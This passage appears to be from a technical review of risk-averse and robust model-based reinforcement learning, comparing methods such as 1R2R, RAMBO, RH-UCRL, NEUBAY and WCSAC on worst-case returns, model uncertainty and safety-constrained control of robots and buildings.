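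The results for 1R2R are similarly mixed. Without resampling, the critic's values diverged in some runs, and the score on the hopper's medium-replay data fell from 92.9 to 55.3. On the hopper's medium-expert data, however, the score was 88.6 without resampling and 81.6 with it, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

A real offline problem doesn't allow picking the best setting by testing each one. Rigter and colleagues also chose RAMBO's settings without testing them, using the size and stability of the critic's values during training. The average was then 65.5, still slightly above CQL's 63.9.

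Lin and colleagues attribute RRPI's results partly to resilience to extreme changes in the dynamics. Their experiments don't test this, because every policy ran in the simulator that produced the data.

### Tasks with real randomness

The robot tasks are deterministic, so all the uncertainty comes from missing data. 1R2R is meant to guard against bad luck as well, and Rigter and colleagues built random tasks to test this. In one, the policy has to exchange 100 units of currency before a deadline while the rate fluctuates. Waiting for a better rate pays off on average but sometimes goes badly. In another, it sets the doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varies at random. The table gives normalised scores, with the average of the worst 10% of runs as the tail measure:

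| Method | Currency, average | Currency, worst 10% | HIV, average | HIV, worst 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1R2R | 78.8 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 53.9 |
| 1R2R without resampling | 99.7 | 31.4 | 56.7 | 41.2 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 80.1 | 61.3 | 64.3 | 47.3 |
| RAMBO | 99.6 | 28.7 | 73.3 | 52.5 |
| CODAC (risk-averse, no model) | 74.0 | 67.6 | 59.9 | 26.7 |

In the currency task, resampling doubled the tail score and lowered the average by about a fifth. RAMBO got nearly the same result as training without resampling. This makes sense because RAMBO maximises the expected return in a bad model, which averages over good and bad luck. One model did almost as well as five, since the danger is a falling exchange rate and the data already show how the rate moves.

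In the HIV experiments, however, RAMBO matched 1R2R in the tail even though it doesn't account for randomness in outcomes. Removing the resampling also made some training runs unstable. Protecting against model errors seems to have helped more here than avoiding risk from random drug effects.

For a larger test, Rigter and colleagues pushed the hopper and walker with random forces, like gusts of wind, at two strengths. These are averages over both robots and both strengths of the return in the worst 10% of runs:

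| Method | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | All twelve datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1R2R | 31.2 | 42.9 | 36.6 | 36.9 |
| RAMBO | 25.5 | 36.2 | 25.6 | 29.1 |
| CODAC | 32.4 | 34.4 | 36.5 | 34.4 |
| CQL | 36.8 | 31.5 | 58.9 | 42.4 |
| TD3+BC | 35.5 | 29.6 | 58.5 | 41.2 |

Rigter and colleagues report that 1R2R does best on the medium and medium-replay data. The medium-replay results clearly support this. On medium data, 1R2R comes within 10% of the best score on the most datasets, but CQL has the higher average. Over all twelve datasets, CQL and TD3+BC have better tail performance than 1R2R, even though neither is designed for risk. TD3+BC keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which is a sound strategy when half the data come from an expert. So 1R2R does have an advantage in random tasks, but it depends on the data and is largest when the recordings are varied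 and mostly mediocre.

1R2R also depends heavily on the recorded data that makes up half of each training batch. On the walker's medium-replay data with strong gusts, the tail score fell from 46.0 to 1.8 when the policy trained on simulated transitions alone. Using 15 networks instead of 5, or 50 candidates instead of 10, brought no general improvement.

### RH-UCRL explores optimistically

Avoiding unfamiliar actions is sensible when the dataset is fixed. But a controller that can still collect data has a reason to try them, because one may turn out to be good, and trying it once improves the models.

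Some online methods are pessimistic even though the policy continues to collect data. In the master's thesis *REAL Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano (2022) trained a second network to pick which of three learned models generates each simulated transition. On three small control tasks, this worked better than trusting the learned dynamics. But a policy that always expects the worst model may never visit the places where the models are wrong.

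Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two things. Their algorithm, RH-UCRL, is optimistic about what the model doesn't know and pessimistic about what the environment may do. For every prediction, the model supplies a mean and an epistemic standard deviation σ, and the algorithm treats everything within β × σ of the mean as plausible. One episode goes like this:

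1. Choose the policy with the best return against its strongest adversary, assuming the most favourable plausible dynamics.
2. Choose the adversary that hurts this policy most, assuming the least favourable plausible dynamics.
3. Run both in the real system and refit the model to the results.

After the last episode, the algorithm returns the policy with the highest pessimistic return from step 2.

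Suppose the model predicts 25.9 °C indoors on an extreme afternoon, with σ = 1 °C and β = 2. Step 1 may use 23.9 °C and step 2 may use 27.9 °C. If the policy then runs on such an afternoon and σ drops to 0.1 °C, the range shrinks to between 25.7 and 26.1 °C, which leaves little room for optimism.

The guarantee concerns regret, the gap between the worst-case return of the best robust policy and that of the policy in use, summed over T episodes of H steps. Up to a constant, it is at most

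Cᴴ × βᴴ × H^1.5 × √(T × Γ)

where Γ measures how hard the model is to learn, and C depends on how fast small differences in state, action or uncertainty can grow in one step. For some standard Gaussian-process models, this rises more slowly than T, so the average gap per episode goes to zero. The proof needs smooth dynamics and a model whose true error stays within β × σ. Neural networks don't meet that second condition automatically, though recalibrating their predictions can help.

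The factor Cᴴ makes the bound useless for deciding how many episodes to run. The number the theory requires grows with C²ᴴ, and C is at least 2 if differences between states can carry over from one step to the next without shrinking. At ten steps, C²ᴴ is then at least about a million.

Curi and colleagues tested RH-UCRL on six simulated robots, where it learned from 200 episodes. They measured worst-case return by freezing each finished policy and training a new adversary against it. RH-UCRL had the best worst-case returns overall when the adversary could apply forces. It was also the only method that found a robust policy for balancing a pendulum. Its average returns were mostly no worse than those of the same algorithm without an adversary, possibly because the adversary pushes the robot into states it would otherwise not have explored.

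The experiments with changed masses show why the adversary has to explore too. In one variant, the adversary responded only to the model's average prediction. On the pendulum, it quickly settled on a small mass and never tried another, so the policy failed with heavier ones. The full method's returns stayed nearly constant across masses on every robot except the walker.

One baseline, EPOpt, trained on 1,000 episodes, whereas its original hopper experiment used 48,000. The comparison is therefore fair only for someone who has no simulator and must run every episode on the real system.

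RH-UCRL also has the practical drawback that the adversary acts in the real system during training. Curi and colleagues give the example of testing a car's brakes on different surfaces, which can be done on a test track. In a building, an engineer could imitate some faults, for example by limiting the compressor's power for an afternoon.

### Adding caution after training

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, leave training alone altogether. They take a finished policy, its critic and its learned models, and use them to plan against bad outcomes while the controller is running. At every step, the method does the following:

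1. Sample many sequences of actions, starting from what the trained policy would do.
2. Simulate each sequence in the learned model. After every predicted step, shift the predicted state a short distance in the direction that lowers the critic's value most.
3. Stop a simulation early if the ensemble's members disagree by more than a set threshold.
4. Add up the predicted rewards and the critic's value of the final state, and concentrate the next samples around the better sequences.
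5. After seven rounds, carry out the first action and start again from the new state.

The size of the shift sets the degree of caution, and an operator can change it without retraining anything.

Herremans and colleagues trained five policies for the hopper and five for the reacher, a robot arm, then changed the hopper's torso mass and friction and the arm's joint damping and gear ratio. Returns fell less with the cautious planning than with the original policy in every test, including tests that changed two parameters at once. Planning without the shifts noticeably helped the arm, but the hopper often improved only with the shifts. The early stopping in step 3 is needed because, without it, the planner exploited errors in the model and the arm did worse than with the original policy.

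The shift can also be too large. On the hopper, shifts from 0.045 to 0.075 worked about equally well, but performance got worse at 0.12. Longer simulations helped up to about 70 steps, after which the model's errors outweighed the benefit. Herremans and colleagues tuned these settings by hand until robustness stopped improving, so an engineer who can't test under changed conditions in advance may not do as well.

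There is no formal guarantee. The critic learned its values in ordinary conditions, so the planner searches for states that are bad for a robot with normal physics. For the hopper, this is probably close enough, since falling over ends the run no matter how much the torso weighs.

Simulating ahead adds computing time at every step, whereas the original policy needs only one pass through a small network. On an RTX 4090, a fast consumer graphics card, one decision took 0.015 seconds for the arm with 5-step simulations and 0.09 seconds for the hopper with 20-step simulations. An older card, an RTX 2080 Ti, took 0.024 and 0.12 seconds. The listed setting for the hopper is 40 steps, which would presumably take about twice as long. An action in the standard hopper task lasts 0.008 seconds, so even the 20-step version is more than ten times too slow for real time. The arm's actions last 0.02 seconds,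 so the RTX 4090 is fast enough for that task. The delay wouldn't matter for a building controller that acts once an hour.

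## What happens when the learned models are wrong?

Learned models can predict a disaster that could never happen (a false hazard), or all fail to predict a real danger (a missed hazard). Worst-case weighting gives false hazards more influence, and it can't detect missed ones. To limit the harm from false hazards, some methods give doubtful predictions less weight, and others train a policy that adapts once it is in use. Adaptive policies have matched pessimistic ones on varied recordings but not on narrow ones. Missed hazards are harder to deal with because the usual warning sign is disagreement between the models, which can greatly understate their error.

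### What a false hazard costs

In the earlier five-model example, policy A returned 100, 95, 90, 60 and 20, and policy B returned 75, 75, 74, 70 and 60. B had the higher average over the worst 40% of models, at 65 to A's 40. Suppose that model 5, where A returns 20, fits the recorded data but wrongly predicts a cooling failure on very hot afternoons. Over the other four models, A averages 86.25 and B averages 73.5, so choosing B for its higher worst-case average lowers the average return by 12.75 points.

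Usually nobody knows whether model 5 is right. Let q be the probability that the real building behaves like model 5, with the rest split equally among the other four. A's expected advantage is then

12.75 × (1 − q) − 40 × q

which is positive as long as q is below about 24%. An engineer may still prefer B at a lower q, because a cooling failure in a heat wave could do more harm than the score suggests. But the ensemble doesn't provide a trustworthy q. Five equally weighted networks imply 20%, and the number five usually reflects computing cost.

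A false hazard also affects training. At α = 0.4, model 5 gets half the weight, so half of the policy's training goes into coping with a failure that doesn't exist. A larger ensemble can make this worse. Suppose each network has an independent 5% chance of inventing a failure in a given situation. With 5 networks, at least one does so in 23% of situations, and with 100 networks, in more than 99%. Training against the minimum of 100 networks would therefore nearly always mean training against an artefact. A tail average is less affected, because at α = 0.4 only about five of the 40 predictions in the tail would be false alarms.

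Reweighting cannot correct for a hazard that every model misses, because any weighted average of the models' predictions lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If all five models predict a return of about 90 in a heat wave and the true return is 20, the estimate stays near 90 for any choice of α, β or KL budget. Networks fitted to the same records share the gaps in those records. If the compressor never tripped during data collection, the records give none of the networks a basis for predicting a trip.

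### Giving doubtful predictions less weight

In 2021, two groups tried roughly the opposite of worst-case weighting. Huang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Reweight Imaginary Transitions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judged each simulated transition by whether it helped the policy learn about the real system:

1. Simulate transitions with the ensemble. A small weighting network gives each one a weight between 0 and 1, based on the state, the action and the spread of the ensemble's predictions.
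2. Update the critic and the policy on the weighted transitions.
3. Measure the loss of the updated critic and policy on real transitions.
4. Adjust the weighting network to lower that loss.

A transition gains weight if learning from it moves the critic and policy in the same direction as learning from real data would. Average returns were higher with the weights than without on five of six simulated robots, for example 4,962 against 2,674 on the walker. On the half-cheetah, returns fell from 11,854 to 9,780, probably because the weights were too low. When Huang and colleagues made the dynamics networks shallower, returns on the four-legged ant dropped sharply without the weights but hardly changed with them.

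Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation*, used a fixed formula:

weight = 0.5 + 1 / (1 + exp(T × V))

V is the variance of the members' mean predictions, and T was 20. The weight is 1 when the members agree and approaches 0.5 as they diverge. When choosing actions in the real system, the algorithm instead adds a bonus for disagreement, so that it collects data where the models are weak. The weights alone worked well on the ant and the walker but poorly on a simulated humanoid, where exploration mattered more.

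These weights work against worst-case weighting. The five temperature models agreed on a 31 °C afternoon and disagreed on a 45 °C one, so Yao and colleagues' formula, with temperatures in °C, gives transitions on the milder afternoon a weight of 0.98 and those on the hotter one 0.5. CVaR at α = 0.4, however, can multiply the weight of the worst predictions for the hot afternoon by 2.5. Both methods are responses to a lack of data, but down-weighting assumes that an alarming prediction is probably wrong, while worst-case weighting guards against the chance that it is right.

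Down-weighting imagined transitions can hide real hazards. Huang and colleagues judge these transitions against collected data, and they suspect that valid ones get too little weight when data is scarce. A realistic heat wave could easily be underweighted for this reason.

Multiplying the two weights would mostly cancel them out. It seems better to use reliability to set each model's probability, then average over the worst outcomes. EPOpt can already do this with its simulators, since it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule and selects bad rollouts separately. Suppose tests on held-out hot days lower model 5's probability from 0.2 to 0.05, and the other models share the rest equally. At α = 0.4, A's tail average rises from 40 to 63.4 and B's from 65 to 69.9. B still scores higher because A is also weak in model 4, but its lead shrinks from 25 points to 6.4. The tests have to include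 hot days because model 5 may be the only correct model, and its disagreement with the others is not in itself evidence against it.

In *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026), the planner scores every candidate plan in each member of a learned ensemble. The method explores using the highest score and trains its value function on the median, with less weight on planning horizons where the members disagree. For policy A, the highest score is 100 and the median is 90, and the hazard in model 5 affects neither, whether or not it is real. A controller that has to survive rare failures would therefore need a lower quantile than the median.

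### The case against pessimism

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that pessimism is often the wrong response to uncertain models. They instead train a policy with memory to maximise the average return across the ensemble. After deployment, the policy can use what has happened so far to identify which model best fits the real system, and adapt its behaviour accordingly.

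The five-model example shows why this could work. A policy that immediately identified the right model, then acted like whichever of A and B does better in that model, would return 100, 95, 90, 70 and 60. Its average of 83 beats both A (73) and B (70.8), and its average over the worst 40% is 65, the same as B's. Real policies need time to find out which model applies, so they would gain less.

Ni and colleagues first tried the idea on a choice between two slot machines, with 100 plays. The data covered only machine 0, which pays out half the time. A method with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always plays machine 0, even if machine 1 is much better. The policy with memory tries machine 1 briefly and then settles on the better one. If, for illustration, ten tries were enough to tell which is better, this policy would get 3 fewer payouts on average than always playing machine 0 when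 machine 1 pays out 20% of the time, and about 30 more when it pays out 80% of the time.

Their full algorithm, NEUBAY, works offline:

1. Fit 100 networks to the recorded data.
2. Pick a recorded moment, along with everything that led up to it, and one network at random.
3. Simulate the policy in that network until the episode ends, or until the ensemble disagrees more than it does anywhere in the recorded data.
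4. Train the policy and critic, both with memory, on a mixture of real and simulated experience.

The rollouts in step 3 often last hundreds of steps, whereas RAMBO uses two or five. Without pessimism, critics tend to overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions, and long rollouts make training less dependent on the critic. The learning target is the sum of H predicted rewards plus the critic's estimate of what follows, multiplied by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, this multiplier is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 250. Prediction errors still build up, so Ni and colleagues also normalise the networks' internal signals, which limits how far a single step can move the predicted state. Without normalisation, predictions in one test diverged after about ten steps.

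Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY had the best average score on 7, and 3 of those leads were statistically significant. These are the averages by benchmark:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D4RL walking and running robots (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL versions of the same robots (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot arm handling objects (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
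| Four-legged robot in a maze (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The results depended heavily on the type of data:

| Recorded data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderately varied | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow | 15 | 3 |

So pessimism still wins on most of the narrow datasets. On the hopper's medium data, NEUBAY scored 54.2 and the best pessimistic method 110.8.

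In a more direct test of pessimism, Ni and colleagues also added a penalty for disagreement to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. On the D4RL robots, a small penalty made no real difference to the average score (80.4), and the largest lowered it to 57.4. The right penalty raised the score on the hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8. But on four of the mazes, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. The pessimistic methods' lead in the mazes therefore probably has other causes too.

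It's less clear how much the policy's memory contributes. Without it, the average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL robots but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on the NeoRL ones. One reason memory didn't help more may be that every policy ran in the simulator that had produced its data, which left little to adapt to. Shortening the rollouts with a much stricter limit on disagreement did far more damage, lowering the D4RL average to 22.5. As with RAMBO, the scores also depend on settings, here two per dataset, that the researchers chose by testing policies in the real environment.

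### Where caution still makes sense

A defender of pessimism can point to the narrow datasets, because many industrial records are narrow, such as those from a building that has followed the same thermostat schedule for two years.

Adaptation also requires that the system survive its mistakes. A bad play on a slot machine loses at most half a payout on average, but a drone that tries an unfamiliar manoeuvre may crash before it can use what it has learned. If the failure in model 5 happened immediately, a policy that started out acting like A would get 20 there, the same as A. In principle, maximising an average over models already accounts for this, since the resulting policy will avoid a manoeuvre if enough of the models predict a bad enough crash. But the share of models that predict a crash must be a fair estimate of its probability, and the reward must reflect how much harm a crash does.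 Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY where the policy can adapt after deployment, and suggest bringing the penalties back in safety-critical uses.

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also train for the average over plausible models, and they accept that pessimistic methods can do better on the standard benchmarks, whose data show little variety. To address the safety worry, they predict a policy's real return before anyone uses it. They use the median return across the models as the forecast, and the spread indicates how far to trust it. On simulated robots, the forecast's average error was less than a quarter of that of fitted Q evaluation, an established method. They also prove that, under standard conditions, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded transitions, so four times the data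 halves it.

A forecast like this would help an engineer decide whether to deploy a policy. But because it averages over the models, it will miss any hazard that they all miss.

### Penalising uncertainty on a real robot

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, tested a pessimistic method on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. Their model has five prediction heads on top of one shared network. The policy trains entirely inside the model, with a reward of

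reward − λ × (disagreement between the five heads)

This penalises uncertain predictions whether they are good or bad, whereas worst-case weighting acts only on the bad ones. The penalty worked only within a fairly narrow range of strengths (λ). The robot learned to walk properly at λ = 1. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the model, but outside it the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With λ at 2 or above, the robot stood still or made small, useless movements.

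For the hardware test, the robot collected about an hour of data, or 180,000 transitions, largely by itself. It followed random speed commands, rejecting any that would have taken it outside a set area. Li and colleagues trained a policy on these data and published a video of the policy running on the robot.

The paper presents the method as a way to do without a physics simulator. However, an appendix reports that policies trained on real data alone performed reasonably well but were not fully stable, partly because the data did not record which feet and knees were touching the ground. Adding simulated data with this contact information made the policies more stable.

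The recordings came from an expert controller and contained no falls or collisions, so the model had no examples of failure to learn from. The penalty helps by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Picking the worst of the five heads' predictions would help less, because none of the heads has learned to predict a fall.

### Disagreement can understate the error

Li and colleagues found that disagreement rose and fell with the prediction error. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined their released model using ten 20-second episodes from the released data. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, but the disagreement was far too small. If its size were accurate, about 68% of errors would fall within one standard deviation, but at 100 steps only 4.6% did. The disagreement would have to be 31 times as large to reach 68%.

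If a building model had the same flaw, its predictions would typically be off by about 3 °C when their spread was 0.1 °C. The hottest of five predictions would usually be only about 0.12 °C above their average, so training against the worst model would barely differ from training against the average one.

Singh attributes part of the overconfidence to the model's design. The five heads share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The released code also feeds the average prediction back to all five heads after every step, which keeps their predictions from diverging as errors accumulate. When each head continued from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose to 33%. Fully separate networks did somewhat better than heads with a shared base (48% against 42% in the larger of two tests), but were also overconfident.

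Enlarging the spread by a different factor for each prediction length fixed the 68% range but not the tails. At 100 steps, two standard deviations covered 84% of errors, compared with 95% for a bell curve, so large errors were more common than the corrected spread implied. This matters when anticipating rare disasters. The study covers one robot with one gait, and Singh trained no policies, so the effect on control is unknown.

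Even the ranking can fail in models that work from camera images. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of model behind Dreamer, an algorithm that compresses each image into a short code and predicts how the code will change. They started 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar states in four simulated tasks. Disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the predicted body positions drifted further from the true ones.

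The likely reason is that the predictions drift towards situations that are common in the training data. A rollout that starts with a robot stumbling could turn into one of it running normally, and every member of the ensemble would agree about the running. The model also systematically overestimated rewards, as one would expect if the common situations are mostly successful ones. In a comparable test, a model that predicted joint positions and speeds directly produced unstable predictions, and its disagreement stayed high. Such a model is more likely to produce false hazards, but the high disagreement at least signals that they may be wrong.

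### Stopping where the models become unreliable

Instead of reweighting doubtful predictions, an algorithm can refuse to use them. Frauenknecht and colleagues end a simulated run in either of two cases:

- The epistemic uncertainty of a single prediction exceeds a threshold.
- The uncertainty added up over the whole run exceeds a second threshold, even though each step looked safe.

Within these limits, their method, Infoprop, treats the ensemble members as noisy measurements of the same truth and removes most of their disagreement from the simulation. For a single number such as temperature, it pulls each prediction towards the ensemble average and keeps only a fraction K of the difference:

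K = σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_E²)

Here σ_A is the aleatoric standard deviation and σ_E the epistemic one. On the 31 °C afternoon from the earlier example, K is about 0.91, so the predictions hardly change. On the 45 °C afternoon, K is about 0.04, and the hottest prediction, 27.3 °C, moves almost to the average of 25.9 °C.

Worst-case weighting of models depends on disagreement between them, but with a sensible threshold the run would stop before using a prediction on which they disagree widely. Where the run continues, the models nearly agree, so favouring the worst of them would gain little. Extra weight could still go to harsh weather or unlucky runs. A combined method might therefore weight conditions inside the reliable region and leave the models' weights equal.

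A threshold on single predictions also requires less of the uncertainty estimate than a penalty does. If the threshold is a quantile of the disagreement in the recorded data, as in NEUBAY, multiplying every disagreement by 31 doesn't change which predictions exceed it. Only the ranking matters, and the ranking was the part of the estimate that held up in Singh's test. The method still fails if the models all make the same wrong prediction. Frauenknecht and colleagues also describe uncertainty in image-based models as underexplored.

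They report results on the Mini Wheelbot, a small, unstable unicycle robot whose policy controls the motor torques directly. After each round of driving, the algorithm refits the ensemble to all the data so far, trains the policy in many parallel simulations and sends it back to the robot. New data enlarge the region where the models are reliable, so later rollouts can go further. With 11 minutes of real driving, the policy clearly outperformed a nonlinear model predictive controller at racing.

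With repeated driving, this approach can discover hazards that the models missed, which it couldn't do with a fixed dataset. If the models all wrongly predict that a turn is safe, the robot falls over, and the fall becomes part of the data for the next round. That is acceptable for a small robot, but a building's occupants shouldn't have to endure a cooling failure to improve the model.

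## Does weighting bad outcomes keep a controller within safety limits?

Giving extra weight to low-return runs makes a controller safer only if the unsafe runs are also the ones with low returns. Otherwise, safety has to be measured separately, usually by counting unsafe events, with a limit set on that measure. Giving extra weight to the runs that do worst on the safety measure has reduced violations in simulated tests, but no method stayed within its limit in every test. A safety filter, which checks each action before the controller carries it out, came closest during training, but it relies on an accurate model and a safe backup controller.

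### When a bonus hides a collision

Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points for arriving, loses 1 point per second and loses 20 points for hitting a person (all invented numbers):

| Run | Calculation | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short route, no collision | 100 − 30 | 70 |
| Short route, collision | 100 − 30 − 20 | 50 |
| Long route, no collision | 100 − 60 | 40 |

Here the run with the collision has a higher return than the safe run on the long route. If worst-case weighting is based on return, the long route counts as the bad case, and training makes the robot less likely to choose it.

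A larger penalty would fix this, but someone has to choose its size. If 1% of trips on the short route end in a collision, training for the mean return favours the long route only when the penalty exceeds 3,000 points. With CVaR at α = 0.05, collisions make up a fifth of the tail, so any penalty above 150 points is enough. Tail weighting therefore reduces the penalty needed, but the robot's safety still depends on a penalty that has to change whenever the routes do. If the long route took 90 seconds, for example, the penalty under CVaR would have to exceed 300 points.

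Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, compared planning to avoid low returns with planning to avoid unsafe states. Their algorithm, CARL, trains an ensemble of models in varied simulators and uses it to plan in an unfamiliar one. One version scores each plan by the worst half of its predicted returns. The other subtracts a penalty from the plan's score for the predicted probability of reaching an unsafe state, such as a car's wheels touching the curb.

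On a half-cheetah with a disabled front foot, the best return within ten episodes was about 1,400 with the safety penalty, nearly 1,200 with no caution and 750 with return-based caution. When a simulated hand had to rotate two balls, return-based caution led to more drops than no caution. Unlike return-based caution, the safety penalty needs labels for unsafe states. It also averages the ensemble's safety predictions, so its advantage came from measuring safety separately rather than from emphasising the worst model.

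### Limiting the cost

Constrained reinforcement learning gives each step both a reward and a cost, which is typically 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The basic problem is to

maximise expected return, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

A common way to solve this constrained problem is the Lagrangian method, which maximises return − λ × (cost − d). The engineer sets the cost limit d but doesn't have to choose a fixed value for the multiplier λ, because the algorithm raises λ while the cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below.

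But this limits only the average cost. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-step example in which each move earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8, yet 81% of its episodes have a cost of 2. Episodes can also exceed the limit by a large amount. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25.

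For costs, the upper tail is the bad one, so CVaR at α is the average cost over the fraction α of episodes with the highest costs. In the second example, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100.

### The largest cost across an ensemble

MPC-RCE, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, introduced, puts the worst-case emphasis on the predictions of a learned ensemble. Like PETS, it plans at every step instead of training a policy network. For each plan it calculates

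predicted reward = Σ γᵗ × (average reward over the networks at step t)

predicted cost = Σ bᵗ × (largest cost over the networks at step t)

where b is a separate discount factor for cost. One action is chosen like this:

1. Draw 500 sequences of eight actions and simulate each one in all four or five networks.
2. Discard every sequence with a predicted violation, and keep the 12 with the highest predicted reward from the rest. If no sequence is safe, keep the 12 with the lowest predicted cost.
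3. Draw new sequences similar to those 12, and repeat for up to eight rounds.
4. Carry out the first action of the best sequence.

The algorithm rules out a plan if even one network predicts a collision. It takes the maximum across networks separately at each step, so a plan's predicted cost can be higher than any one network predicts. If one network predicts a violation only at step 2 and another only at step 5, the algorithm counts two violations before discounting.

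The tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas or touching vases. Liu and colleagues compared MPC-RCE with two planners that subtract a large penalty for violations from the reward. These are the average numbers of violations in the first 10,000 training steps:

| Task | MPC-RCE | Same search with a penalty | Random search with a penalty |
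| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point robot, level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, level 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car robot, level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car robot, level 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

MPC-RCE's rewards were slightly lower. Liu and colleagues gave all three planners the same learned models and method of simulating plans, so the table mainly shows the benefit of discarding unsafe plans instead of penalising them. No experiment replaced the largest cost with the average cost, so the contribution of the worst-case emphasis is unknown.

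The planner's limit is zero violations, and it exceeded that limit during training on all four tasks. The algorithm learns what is unsafe from examples of unsafe states, so some violations are unavoidable. Still, it needed far less experience than model-free methods. On the first task it converged after about 10,000 steps, including 5,000 random ones, compared with 4 million for a Lagrangian method.

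### Caution about the dynamics

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the emphasis to uncertainty about the dynamics, but without a learned dynamics model. Their algorithm takes a recorded transition and stretches or shrinks the change in each variable by up to 20%. If a pole's angle went from 5 to 6 degrees, the alternatives lie between 5.8 and 6.2 degrees. The algorithm draws five alternatives for every transition, and its critic for costs learns from

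target = cost + γ × Σ wᵢ × (predicted future cost from alternative i)

with the most costly alternative first. The weights are

wᵢ = g(i/5) − g((i − 1)/5), where g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + 0.75)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They come to 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. If the predicted future costs are 10, 6, 5, 5 and 4, the weighted average is about 7.5, whereas the plain average is 6. The critic for rewards uses the same weights, starting with the lowest value. Unlike in exponential tilting, the weights depend only on the ranking, so the units don't matter.

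Queeney and Benosman prove that their weighting of bad outcomes is equivalent to a robust constrained problem, in which the policy maximises its worst-case return while keeping its worst-case cost within the limit. Separate adversaries for return and cost may reweight the altered dynamics at every state and action. One calculation may therefore assume larger movements than expected and the other smaller ones, although a real robot cannot make both at once.

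They trained policies on five simulated tasks with a cart-pole, a walker and a four-legged robot, each in one simulator, and limited unsafe steps to an average of 100 out of 1,000. They then tested the policies with different pole lengths, torso lengths or torso densities. Rewards and costs are relative to standard constrained training:

| Method | Limit met under changed dynamics | Reward | Cost |
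| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered transitions, plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Altered transitions, risk-averse weights | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomisation, same parameter as in the tests | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Altering the transitions raised the share of tests within the safety limit by 23 percentage points, and the risk-averse weights added only 6 more. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require guessing which parameter will change. Domain randomisation does, and it barely helped when it varied friction or pole mass but the tests varied something else.

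Even so, the policies broke the limit in a fifth of the tests. The limit also applies to the average over episodes, so a policy that meets it can still go far over it in some episodes.

### The tail of the cost distribution

WCSAC, short for Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, limits the tail directly. It replaces the average cost in the Lagrangian method with an estimate of the cost's CVaR. In the original version, one network predicts the mean of the future cost and another its variance. Assuming a normal distribution,

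CVaR = mean + φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α × standard deviation

where φ is the normal density. The factor before the standard deviation is 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 1.75 at α = 0.1. With a mean cost of 15, a standard deviation of 8 and a limit of 25, a policy passes at α = 0.5 (21.4) but fails at α = 0.1 (29.0), and the multiplier rises.

Costs don't follow a normal distribution when disasters are rare. The policy with a cost of 100 in a tenth of its episodes has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the formula gives an average of about 63 for the worst tenth, far below the true 100. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022), Yang and colleagues also estimate the distribution's quantiles, which can represent such a skewed distribution.

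A more flexible critic can still be wrong. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that if WCSAC's critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small and the controller violates its safety limits. The paper's algorithm instead sets the penalty multiplier from the costs of actual episodes.

### When caution stops exploration

Overestimating the cost causes the opposite problem. A cautious policy may then never visit the states where its critic is wrong, much like a policy that always expects the worst model. Successful runs may never happen, whereas in blindness to success they do.

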